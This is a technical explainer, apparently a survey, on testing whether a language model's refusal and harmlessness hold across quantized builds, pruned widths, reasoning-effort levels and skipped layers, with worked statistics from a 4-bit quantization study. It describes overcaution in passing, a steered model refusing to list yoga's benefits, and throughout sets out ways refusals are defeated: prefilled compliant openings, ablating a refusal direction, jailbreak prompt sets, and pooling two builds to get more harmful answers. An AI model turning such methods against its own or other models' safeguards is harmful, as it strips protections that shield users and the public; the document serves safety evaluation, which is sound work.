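# Testing whether an AI model's safety behavior holds at every capability setting

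## The settings that change a model's capability, and the safety behaviors at stake

Companies train large language models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and the like. The same trained model often runs in several forms. A laptop may hold a copy whose numbers have been rounded, a paid service may let customers buy more or less reasoning, and an engineer may remove part of the network to make it faster. Each of these changes trades capability against the cost of running the model. Testers usually check safety in one form and assume that the others behave the same way, but experiments can test that assumption.

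The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model has billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The weights are arranged in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer changes these numbers by adding to them. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for each possible next token. Inside a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block passes the result through a wide row of simple units called neurons.

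Developers first train a model to continue ordinary text. The resulting base model continues harmful text as readily as any other. Developers then train it for safety by showing it examples of good replies, then rewarding replies that people or other models prefer. This adjusts the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so the model has no separate safety part that someone could inspect after changing the rest.

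In this report, a setting is one value of one capability control, such as 4-bit weights. A configuration is the full combination of settings a model runs with. The reference configuration is the one whose safety results testers already know.

### Four controls

Precision is how finely the computer stores each weight. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.337 and 0.262 both become 0.3. People lower the precision to save space. A model with eight billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The lower-precision model is called a quantized build, and there are many formats for making one. Developers publish some builds, but anyone who can download the weights can make another, so the person who sets the precision is often a third party who was not involved in the safety training.

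Width is how much of each layer runs. *MatFormer* (2023), from Google DeepMind and three universities, describes a model whose feed-forward neurons are ordered by importance, so that the first eighth, quarter or half of them can work alone as a sub-network. With 8,192 neurons in a layer, the narrowest version runs the first 1,024. An operator can also pick a different width at each layer. Four widths and 24 layers give about 280 trillion combinations, though *MatFormer* mentions only hundreds of accurate ones. A more recent design, *ShellElastic* (2026), also narrows the attention blocks and the token lists. The developer decides which widths to train, and whoever deploys the model picks among them. Third parties can also prune a model that was not designed for pruning.

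Reasoning effort controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. OpenAI's programming documentation lists values from none through low, medium and high to max, but not every model supports all of them. OpenAI's *model guidance* gives GPT-6.1 Sol five levels, with medium as the default and no way to switch reasoning off. With both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer calling the model sets the level in each request, and a request without a level gets the default. The level does not fix the amount of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether to think at all, at every level.

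*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways developers build the effort setting. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Qwen3 has a token budget, and the software interrupts its reasoning when the budget runs out. Kimi K3's training penalized attempts that ran over a budget for the problem. "Low" may therefore mean different things on different models. The setting can have a large effect on capability. GPT-5.6-luna solved 25% of a set of competition mathematics problems with reasoning off and 97% at its highest tested level. A higher level does not always raise the score. GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 85% to 82% on a set of terminal tasks between the two highest levels tested, although with one run per task that could be noise.

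Depth is how many layers a token passes through. In early exit, a 32-layer model might produce a token from the output of layer 20 without running the last 12. In layer skipping, it might bypass layers 18 and 23 and run all the others. The choice is usually automatic. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) describes some methods that stop when the model's confidence in its next token is high enough, and others that add a router, a small trained network that picks layers for each token. Two words in the same sentence can therefore take different paths. Looped models, a related family, send each token through the same layers several times and can answer after any pass.

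A configuration combines all four settings, for instance a 4-bit build at full width, high effort and full depth. A different person or program may have set each value, without any coordination between them.

### Refusal, false refusal, harmlessness and honesty

A refusal is a reply that declines a request as harmful or against the rules. The oldest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted any reply that contained an item from a list with entries such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This worked tolerably on models that refused in set wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found 72% identical. Newer models give reasons and vary their wording, so an old phrase list undercounts their refusals. It can also distort a comparison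 between effort levels of the same model, if the level changes how the model words its refusals but not how often it refuses.

Most recent work instead uses a judge, a language model that labels another model's replies. The labels depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) includes the instructions it used for AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to models with tools. They count a reply as a refusal if it steers the user toward a legal alternative, but not if the model gave up because of a technical fault. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that wording alone cannot reliably separate "I won't" from "I can't", which is a major reason to use a judge.

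*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives its judge a third label, non-response, for replies that neither refuse nor answer. This label matters more when comparing settings than in most safety work, because a heavily rounded or cut model sometimes produces gibberish. If there are only two labels, phrase matching counts gibberish as compliance and a harm judge counts it as safe, so the same broken model can look dangerous or well behaved depending on the scoring method.

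A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Testers must also decide which replies count as false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had its human raters include replies that seem helpful but withhold the core of what the user asked for. Testers need to measure false refusals as well as responses to harmful requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on deliberately hard prompts. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% and refused 44.9%. If a setting made Qwen3-8B behave more like GPT-OSS-20B, a test with only harmful prompts would show the drop in harmful compliance but miss the rise in false refusals.

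Harmlessness is broader than refusal. A harmless model does not give dangerous help or demean people, and it can avoid both without refusing, for example by answering only the innocent part of a question. The usual measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues scored it separately from refusal, using a classifier trained to detect harmful content. Papers differ in which replies they count as unsafe. Ri and colleagues count every reply that complies, while Li and Harris count replies that a classifier marks as harmful. Two papers can therefore correctly report different rates for the same model on the same prompts.

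Honesty is the hardest of the four to score. An honest model does not assert what its own information contradicts or mislead the person it is talking to, but testers mostly measure whether its answers are true. One common multiple-choice score, MC2, is the share of probability that a model puts on the true answers to a question. Li and Harris report it among general capability tests, next to school-style knowledge questions, which is reasonable because a weakened configuration can fail such a test from ignorance. A falling score is therefore good evidence that users will read more false statements, but weak evidence of dishonesty. A stricter test would ask the same question twice, once plainly and once with a reason to lie, and compare the answers.

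Nearly all of this work uses the same few prompt sets. Some include jailbreaks, prompts an attacker built to get around a refusal.

| Prompt set | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 500 bluntly worded harmful instructions | Refusal |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests in several categories, with standard attacks and a standard classifier | Unsafe-response rate, with and without jailbreaks |
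| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests, plain and disguised, and harmless lookalikes | Unsafe-response rate and false refusal |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast | False refusal |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception | Truthfulness, standing in for honesty |
| BBQ | Questions about members of social groups, many with too little information for an answer | Reliance on stereotypes |

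The older sets of harmful prompts have become easy. Ri and colleagues left out the standard ones because the models they studied scored near the limit on them, which left little room to tell the models apart. The same problem arises when comparing settings of a single model. If the reference configuration refuses a prompt by a wide margin, a moderately weakened copy will refuse it too, so the prompt won't reveal the weakening.

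### Why safety might not carry over

The simplest reason is that training covers only some configurations. At each training step, *MatFormer* picks one of four widths at random and uses it in every layer, so mixtures of widths are never trained directly. These mixtures are still accurate, but the evidence covers only prediction error and ordinary tasks, and refusing a harmful request is a different skill. Rounding usually happens after training has ended. Routers that skip layers are trained to save computation while keeping the output fluent and correct. Li and Harris found that every such model they tested gave more unsafe responses than the full model it was built from, even where performance on ordinary tasks held up.

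Training at every setting may not be enough either. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied a standard preference-training method to all four passes of a looped model at once. The resulting model was no safer under attack than one trained with the ordinary version of the method, and its safety still differed from one pass to the next.

Two findings from 2024 raised a more specific worry. The first concerns how much a refusal depends on its opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Llama-2-7B-Chat was given 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Forcing its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced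 that to 2.1%. This suggests that safety training mostly made a few opening words likely, and that the model's ordinary tendency to continue a sentence sensibly produced the rest of the refusal.

To check this they compared the safety-trained and base models token by token. At position *k* of a harmful answer, they measured

D(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)),

where x is the request, y_<k is the answer so far, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models continued it in much the same manner. When the researchers supplied a growing number of harmful opening tokens, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers went from near zero to above 50%.

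Qi and colleagues attribute this to cases missing from training. People who write example replies do not write ones that start to help and then refuse. In the reward stage, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this into a theory in which training takes the shortcut because a base model reliably finishes whatever it has begun.

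A small numerical error can leave a model's response to most prompts unchanged but turn a few refusals into answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference configuration gives a probability of 0.90 to a first token that begins a refusal and 0.10 to "Sure". The gap between their scores, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. If rounding the weights reduces that gap by 1, the probability of refusing falls to 0.77, and a model that always picks the most likely token still refuses. On a borderline prompt with a refusal probability of 0.55, the same error lowers it to 0.31, and the model answers instead.

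Both models in that experiment are small and old, and developers have since tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains reasoning models for safety, reports that divergence on safety prompts stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. Testers therefore need to measure whether a given current model is shallow in the 2024 sense.

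The second finding concerns the activations. Arditi and colleagues took 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion weights and ran each on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations for each group at a chosen layer and token position and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The vector r is a direction in the space of activations. Removing each activation's component along r made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests. Adding r to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those requests. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

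If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, then a setting that weakens that direction, or skips the layers that write or read it, could remove refusal while leaving other skills nearly intact. Arditi and colleagues' experiment does not test this hypothesis, because they targeted the direction deliberately. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random disturbance puts on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along any one direction. Rounding errors and missing layers are not random, so this argument isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to expect that many settings will not especially harm refusal.

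According to *Minionese* (2026), later researchers found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, rather than a single one, and found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The split between recognizing harm and refusing matters most for depth. Li and Harris could detect harmful intent in a model's middle layers, but running or skipping one later layer could still change whether the reply was safe.

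### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

Both 2024 findings come from models that answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so its opening tokens are not yet the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied the point at which the outcome, refusal or compliance, becomes fixed. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models, sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers for each chain, and scored how far each answer complied. Answers that shared a chain of thought agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the written reasoning partly determined how far the model complied.

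They then examined 32 prompts per model on which the outcome depended strongly on the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On a request about identity theft, when the chain opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to" do it, the model refused in all 15 attempts. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer had trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome developed gradually. Removing a refusal direction still raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in older chat models, and it typically lowered their performance on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

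Ri and colleagues were more doubtful that reasoning changes whether a model refuses. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, and it predicted refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always ended in the same outcome. Switching reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, and where it did change, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

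The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose to look closely at the minority of prompts where the reasoning makes the difference, while Ri and colleagues averaged over large pools in which the outcome for most prompts is settled early. Changing the effort level probably won't change a model's behavior on most prompts. But switching reasoning on did change it for up to 30% of prompts in some groups, which is too many to assume that none will be affected.

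Another reason to treat effort as a safety setting is that refusals may depend partly on the model's written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that activations and written reasoning both contribute to refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and that interfering with the activations overturned refusals far more often when the reasoning was removed. This result comes from one small model under deliberate interference. If it holds more widely, a low effort level removes written reasoning that supports refusal, leaving the model more dependent on activations that rounding or skipped layers may damage.

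## Stating the claim and measuring a change between two settings

A claim that a model's safety holds at every setting can mean at least three things, and a product can satisfy one while failing another. In the formulas below, u(c) is the unsafe-response rate at configuration c, and c₀ is the reference configuration.

A fixed-limit claim puts the same ceiling L on every configuration:

u(c) ≤ L for every c.

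A relative claim allows each configuration to be worse than the reference by at most a margin m:

u(c) − u(c₀) ≤ m for every c.

An average claim concerns actual use. If w(c) is the share of harmful requests that reach configuration c, the claim is

Σ w(c) · u(c) ≤ L.

The table applies all three to invented products, with L at 10% and m at 5 percentage points. In each product, 90% of harmful requests reach the reference configuration, 9% reach a 4-bit build and 1% reach a low-effort configuration.

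| Product | Reference | 4-bit build | Low effort | Fixed limit | Relative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 9% | 4% | holds | fails | holds (2.7%) |
| B | 12% | 14% | 13% | fails | holds | fails (12.2%) |
| C | 2% | 3% | 40% | fails | fails | holds (2.5%) |

Product A stays under the ceiling in every configuration, but its 4-bit build gives more than four times as many harmful answers as the configuration the developer has results for. Product B behaves much the same in every configuration and is too unsafe in all of them. Product C does badly only in configurations that get little traffic, so its average looks fine.

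If both use the same limit L, the fixed-limit claim implies the average claim, because an average of numbers below 10% is also below 10%. The relative claim implies the fixed-limit claim only if the reference rate is at most L − m, which is 5% here. The average claim does not imply the fixed-limit claim, nor does the fixed-limit claim imply the relative claim.

The average claim gives little assurance against deliberate misuse. Its weights describe past traffic, and people who want harmful answers can change where they send their requests. If they all switched to low effort in product C, the average would rise from 2.5% to 40%. For a model that anyone can download, nobody knows the weights. The average claim makes more sense for harms that users run into by accident, since those users aren't looking for the weakest configuration.

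Testers often have safety results for one configuration and want to know whether they carry over to another. The relative claim fits this case, and most of the methods below test it. However, a passing result is reassuring only to the extent that the reference configuration is itself safe, as product B shows.

### Capability and false refusals

All three formulas count every harmful answer equally, although a harmful answer does more damage if it works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, cites earlier work in which a large share of supposed jailbreak successes turned out to be invented or useless instructions. The audit's own labelers marked a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, whether or not the instructions would have worked.

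A rough correction is to multiply u(c) by h(c), the share of harmful answers at configuration c that would actually help someone. Suppose a heavily rounded build answers 20% of harmful requests, but only one answer in 50 works, so it gives real help on 0.4% of requests. If a high-effort configuration answers only 4% of them but half of its answers work, it gives real help on 2%, five times as much. Differences in h(c) of this size are plausible for technical requests, because reasoning effort alone can greatly change what a model can do. A tester can allow for this by setting a lower limit or a smaller margin at the more capable configurations. The correction matters less for harms such as abusive text, which even a weak model can write. Because h(c) is hard to measure, the choice of limit remains partly a judgment.

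The formulas also leave out false refusals. A configuration that refused everything would satisfy all of them. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gives a way to separate a model that has become better at recognizing harm from one that has merely become quicker to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the two quantities are

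discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily. Suppose one configuration refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and 11%. A test with only harmful prompts would show a 10-point improvement. But discriminability is 2.49 in the first and 2.51 in the second, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its criterion has dropped from 0.40 to −0.03.

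Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In all 13 models, the criterion was lower under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Discriminability changed much less, and in no consistent direction. They tested three of the models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and a system prompt is not a capability setting. Still, the result gives reason to expect that some apparent safety gains between configurations will be changes in readiness to refuse. A relative claim therefore needs a second line, with its own margin, for the false-refusal rate.

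### The same prompts and a null build

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether refusal carries over to quantized builds of three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya compared each model at 16 bits per weight with its quantized builds, mainly the one made by the default 4-bit conversion in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya fixed the main tests and the decision rules before collecting the data for them.

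There were two main tests. In the supplied-opening test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, each with the first few words of a compliant reply for the model to continue, which makes refusal harder. In the jailbreak test, each model received 400 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and began its own reply. A judge then read each request and reply and decided whether the reply fully or partly did what the request asked.

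Every prompt went to both builds. Only the prompts that one build refuses and the other answers show how the builds differ. If a tester gave each build its own set of prompts, one set might be harder by chance, and that difference would be mixed with the effect of rounding.

A tester also needs to know how much disagreement to expect when nothing important has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with an identical command on 25,282 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Moving to different hardware or software changed 2.4 to 2.8%. Average accuracy barely moved in either case. Answers change because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which varies from run to run.

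Kaya's own reruns produced identical text, so they could not provide a baseline for comparison. The study instead used an 8-bit build as a null, because it differs so little from the reference that its behavior should not change. The 8-bit build gave the reference's replies to harmless prompts almost the same probability as the reference did. But in the supplied-opening test, only 8% of its replies matched the reference's word for word for Qwen2.5-3B, 35% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the resulting churn and the paired shifts for both builds. A positive shift means more compliance with harmful requests.

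| Model | 8-bit churn, supplied opening | 8-bit shift, supplied opening | 4-bit shift, supplied opening | 4-bit shift, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

None of the 8-bit shifts differed significantly from zero. The builds disagreed with the reference on up to a tenth of the prompts, but about as often in one direction as in the other. Kaya attributes this to many replies with a supplied opening being so close to the boundary between complying and refusing that a tiny change in the weights can move them either way.

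A single prompt that the reference refused and the 4-bit build answered is very weak evidence of an overall decline, since the 8-bit null produces such prompts too. High churn is not good evidence either. Kübler and colleagues tested one 8-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B that changed 8.7% of scores with no loss of accuracy, and another that changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

Churn is still worth reporting. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) reviewed 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original and found that churn was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 of those comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. Churn also matters directly for safety, because someone who can try both builds gets a harmful answer whenever either gives one.

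### Working through the Llama result

On the jailbreak test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the 400 prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Kaya reports that the model complied with 54 prompts only at 16 bits and with 13 only at 4 bits. These rates and counts imply that it complied with 126 prompts at both settings and refused 207 at both.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not |
|---|---|---|
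| 16-bit model complied | 126 | 54 |
| 16-bit model did not | 13 | 207 |

The shift is (13 − 54)/400, a fall of 10.3 percentage points. The churn is (13 + 54)/400, or 16.8%. With access to both builds, a user could get compliance on 193 prompts, or 48%, even though the 4-bit build looks safer by itself.

The exact McNemar test asks how surprising a split of 54 to 13 would be if rounding had no net effect. In that case each of the 67 disputed prompts would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is twice the chance of 13 or fewer heads in 67 tosses:

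p = 2 × Σ C(67, i) / 2⁶⁷, summed from i = 0 to 13, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Chance does not plausibly explain a split that lopsided. On the same prompts, the 8-bit null shifted by only −1.3 points (95% interval: −3.8 to +1.0).

With fewer disputed prompts, the exact test can be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked thousands of scenarios with up to 100 pairs. When there was no real difference, the exact test's false alarm rate always stayed below 4%, although the nominal rate was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In one of their medical examples, a split of 7 to 1 gives 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p. A cautious test protects patients from useless treatments in drug research, but it makes a real loss of safety easier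 to miss, which is a reason to prefer mid-p when the counts are small.

A p-value gives no sense of the size of the change, so a tester also needs an interval. Score each prompt −1 if only the 16-bit model complied, +1 if only the 4-bit build complied, and 0 if they agreed. The average score is the shift, −0.1025. The average squared score is the churn, 0.1675, because every disputed prompt contributes 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

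0.1675 − 0.1025² = 0.1570.

The standard error is the square root of 0.1570/400, or 0.0198. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from −14.1 to −6.4 points. Kaya used a bootstrap, which recalculates the shift on many random resamples of the prompts, and got −14.0 to −6.2.

Treating the two runs as if they used different prompts would have given a standard error of 0.034 and an interval from −17.0 to −3.5. Pairing made the interval about 40% narrower without requiring more prompts. The simple calculation becomes unreliable when there are few disputed prompts, which is common when both rates are near zero. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that take images, uses Newcombe's method for its paired intervals and reports both disputed counts with every result so that readers can recompute the McNemar test.

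### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the supplied-opening test, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the 16-bit model. Among the prompts where only one of the two complied, it was the 4-bit build on 68 and the 16-bit model on 33. The other two models showed no significant change. When Kaya pooled all three models, the split was 138 to 112, which was not significant (p = 0.11), so an average over models would have hidden the change in Qwen2.5-3B.

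Llama-3.2-3B had no shift in that test but complied less in the jailbreak test. Kaya had first seen this effect on a development set of 200 other prompts, where compliance fell by 14.5 points. On the same set, Qwen3-4B appeared to comply 10.0 points more often. The 400 new prompts confirmed the Llama effect, but the Qwen3-4B effect shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The largest effects in a first look at the data are usually partly luck, so a tester needs new prompts to confirm them.

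The Llama build's compliance with harmful requests seems to have fallen because the model became readier to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, not because it got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kaya also gave the models 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The 16-bit Llama model refused 9.5% of them and the 4-bit build refused 15.2%. Their refusal rates on XSTest's plainer harmless prompts were almost the same. If every failure to comply with a harmful request counts as a refusal, the formulas above give a discriminability of 1.44 at 16 bits and 1.42 at 4 bits for the jailbreak-style results, while the criterion falls from 0.59 to 0.32. Kaya had not planned the comparison on these harmless prompts in advance, and the scoring rules for the harmful and harmless sets differ somewhat.

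Lost capability does not explain the two shifts either. Kaya measured it by how much less probability each build gave to the reference's replies to harmless prompts. By that measure, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models at 4 bits but had the largest shift in the jailbreak test. A different 4-bit format, MXFP4, damaged Qwen2.5-3B more than the default format did but left its compliance in the supplied-opening test unchanged. Kaya ran no ordinary task benchmarks, which might have tracked the shifts better.

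### Showing that a difference is small enough

A test that finds no significant difference has not shown that two builds behave alike. Suppose a tester uses 50 prompts and the churn is 10%, so the two builds differ on five of them. Even if the new build gave the harmful answer on all five, the exact p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester picks a margin, m, in advance, and the data have to rule out any shift larger than that. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One has to reject a true shift of −m or below, and the other a true shift of +m or above. If each test uses a 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −m and +m.

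Kaya's margin was 5 points. In the supplied-opening test, the Llama build's 90% interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0, so it passed. In the jailbreak test, the calculation above gives a 90% interval from −13.5 to −7.0, entirely beyond the margin. For Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening, the same calculation gives +3.3 to +9.1. That build is worse than the reference, but it is unclear whether it is worse by more than 5 points. Such a comparison should be reported as unresolved at that margin, and resolving it requires more prompts.

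A shift can also be statistically significant and still small enough to pass. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured how the software around a model affects safety scores, used a margin of 2 points. One scaffold, ReAct, differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.017) but was equivalent to it by that margin. The same study warns that a fixed margin has different implications at different baselines, and Kaya's data contain an example. With no supplied opening, Qwen2.5-3B gave 9 harmful replies to the 562 requests at 16 bits and 24 at 4 bits. The shift of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3) passes a 5-point margin, even though the number of harmful replies was more than two and a half times as high at 4 bits. When the reference rate is close to zero, a tester should choose a much smaller margin or state it as a ratio.

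The margin and the churn together determine how many prompts a test needs. If the true shift is zero, the standard error is √(churn/N). For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when the builds really are equivalent, the number of prompts is

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × churn / m².

The 1.645 is the critical value for each one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% chance of failure between the two tests, 10% each, as Lakens's formula requires. At 10% churn and a 5-point margin, N is 8.564 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or 343 prompts.

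| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 103 | 643 |
| 10% | 343 | 2,141 |
| 18% | 617 | 3,854 |

Singh's planning formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives 248 prompts for the middle case. With that many prompts, the chance of passing both tests is only about 60%. But 248 is the correct number for the relative claim as stated at the start, because that claim limits only increases and so needs just one of the two tests. A tester who runs only that test would pass the Llama build without noticing that its behavior had changed by 10 points, and would depend on the harmless prompts to reveal the problem.

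These numbers all assume that the true shift is zero. If the 4-bit build is actually 2 points worse, the test has to distinguish a 2-point shift from the 5-point margin, and the middle case needs about 685 prompts. The number of prompts needed grows without limit as the true shift approaches the margin. A tester can use the churn of a null build as a first estimate, but churn will probably be higher at the setting under test. Kaya's 4-bit builds had roughly twice the churn of the 8-bit ones.

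Prompts on which the builds almost never disagree add running time but little information. Kübler and colleagues looked for such questions by running the unmodified model ten times with some randomness. Of 12,032 questions, 5,604 had the same result in all ten runs. Without those questions, the test would still have caught 2,116 of the 2,472 changes that a 4-bit build caused. The same method should help with refusal, where many standard prompts are too easy to reveal anything, but it has two drawbacks. First, it changes the scale of the margin, so 5 points on a half-sized set corresponds to about 2.5 points on the full one. Second, the discarded prompts include some on which the original model is consistent and the new build fails, and these may be the failures a safety tester most wants to find.

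Few published comparisons meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None included a numerical margin stated in advance, and five included too little information for a reader to assess them.

### Errors in the labels

The calculations so far take the judge's labels as correct. If q₁ is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and q₀ the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless, then a true rate θ produces a measured rate of

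(q₀ + q₁ − 1) θ + (1 − q₀),

as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out for judges in general. If the judge makes the same errors on both builds, the constant cancels when a tester subtracts one rate from the other, and the shift shrinks by the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.7, the factor is 0.6. A true increase of 8 points then looks like 4.8 and could slip inside a 5-point margin. A noisy judge therefore makes equivalence easier to establish, which is the wrong direction for a safety test.

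Judge errors that differ between the builds are worse, because they can show a change where there is none. Suppose both builds give harmful replies to 40% of requests, but the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies from the reference build and only 80% from the other, whose wording is less familiar. The second build will appear 4 percentage points safer. This is a realistic worry, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the replies and which attack had produced them. The audit covered only replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so its cases were harder than average.

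Human labels are the usual check, but they are expensive, and Kaya's design shows how to use them selectively. For the supplied-opening test, Kaya labeled every pair in which the judge had called one reply harmful and the other harmless, plus 25 random pairs that the judge had called harmful on both sides and 25 that it had called harmless on both sides. This made 400 pairs across the three models. Kaya saw the two replies in random order, without the format or the judge's label. Each pair then counted in proportion to the number of prompts it represented.

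The human labels matched the judge's on 78 to 90% of replies, depending on the model. They also confirmed the Qwen2.5-3B shift. Among the pairs whose two replies the judge had rated differently, human labelers marked only the 4-bit reply as harmful 34 times and only the 16-bit reply 9 times. But the overall shift based on human labels was +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure, with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4.

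The interval is wide because few labels determine the estimate. The 34-to-9 split accounts for only (34 − 9)/562, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from the 50 random pairs. The judge had classified 393 pairs as harmless on both sides and Kaya labeled 25 of them, so each of those labels represents about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The direction of the shift is well supported, since it is the same under the judge, the human labels and a second judge, Llama Guard, but its size is uncertain. Labeling more of the pairs that the judge classified as harmless would have reduced that uncertainty most.

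Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge came from replies that the test cut short. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies reached that cap. Many opened with a sort of disclaimer, started to comply and were then cut off. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained harmful content, while Kaya counted one that had clearly begun to deliver it. They disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. Truncation probably did not cause the shifts, because tripling the cap on 150 prompts left the Llama shift at −10.7 points and changed the Qwen2.5-3B shift from +4.0 to +6.0. Truncation is a greater concern when the configurations being compared produce replies of different lengths, because a fixed cap would cut off more replies from one than from the other.

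Where a tester has human labels, inverting the formula gives a corrected rate:

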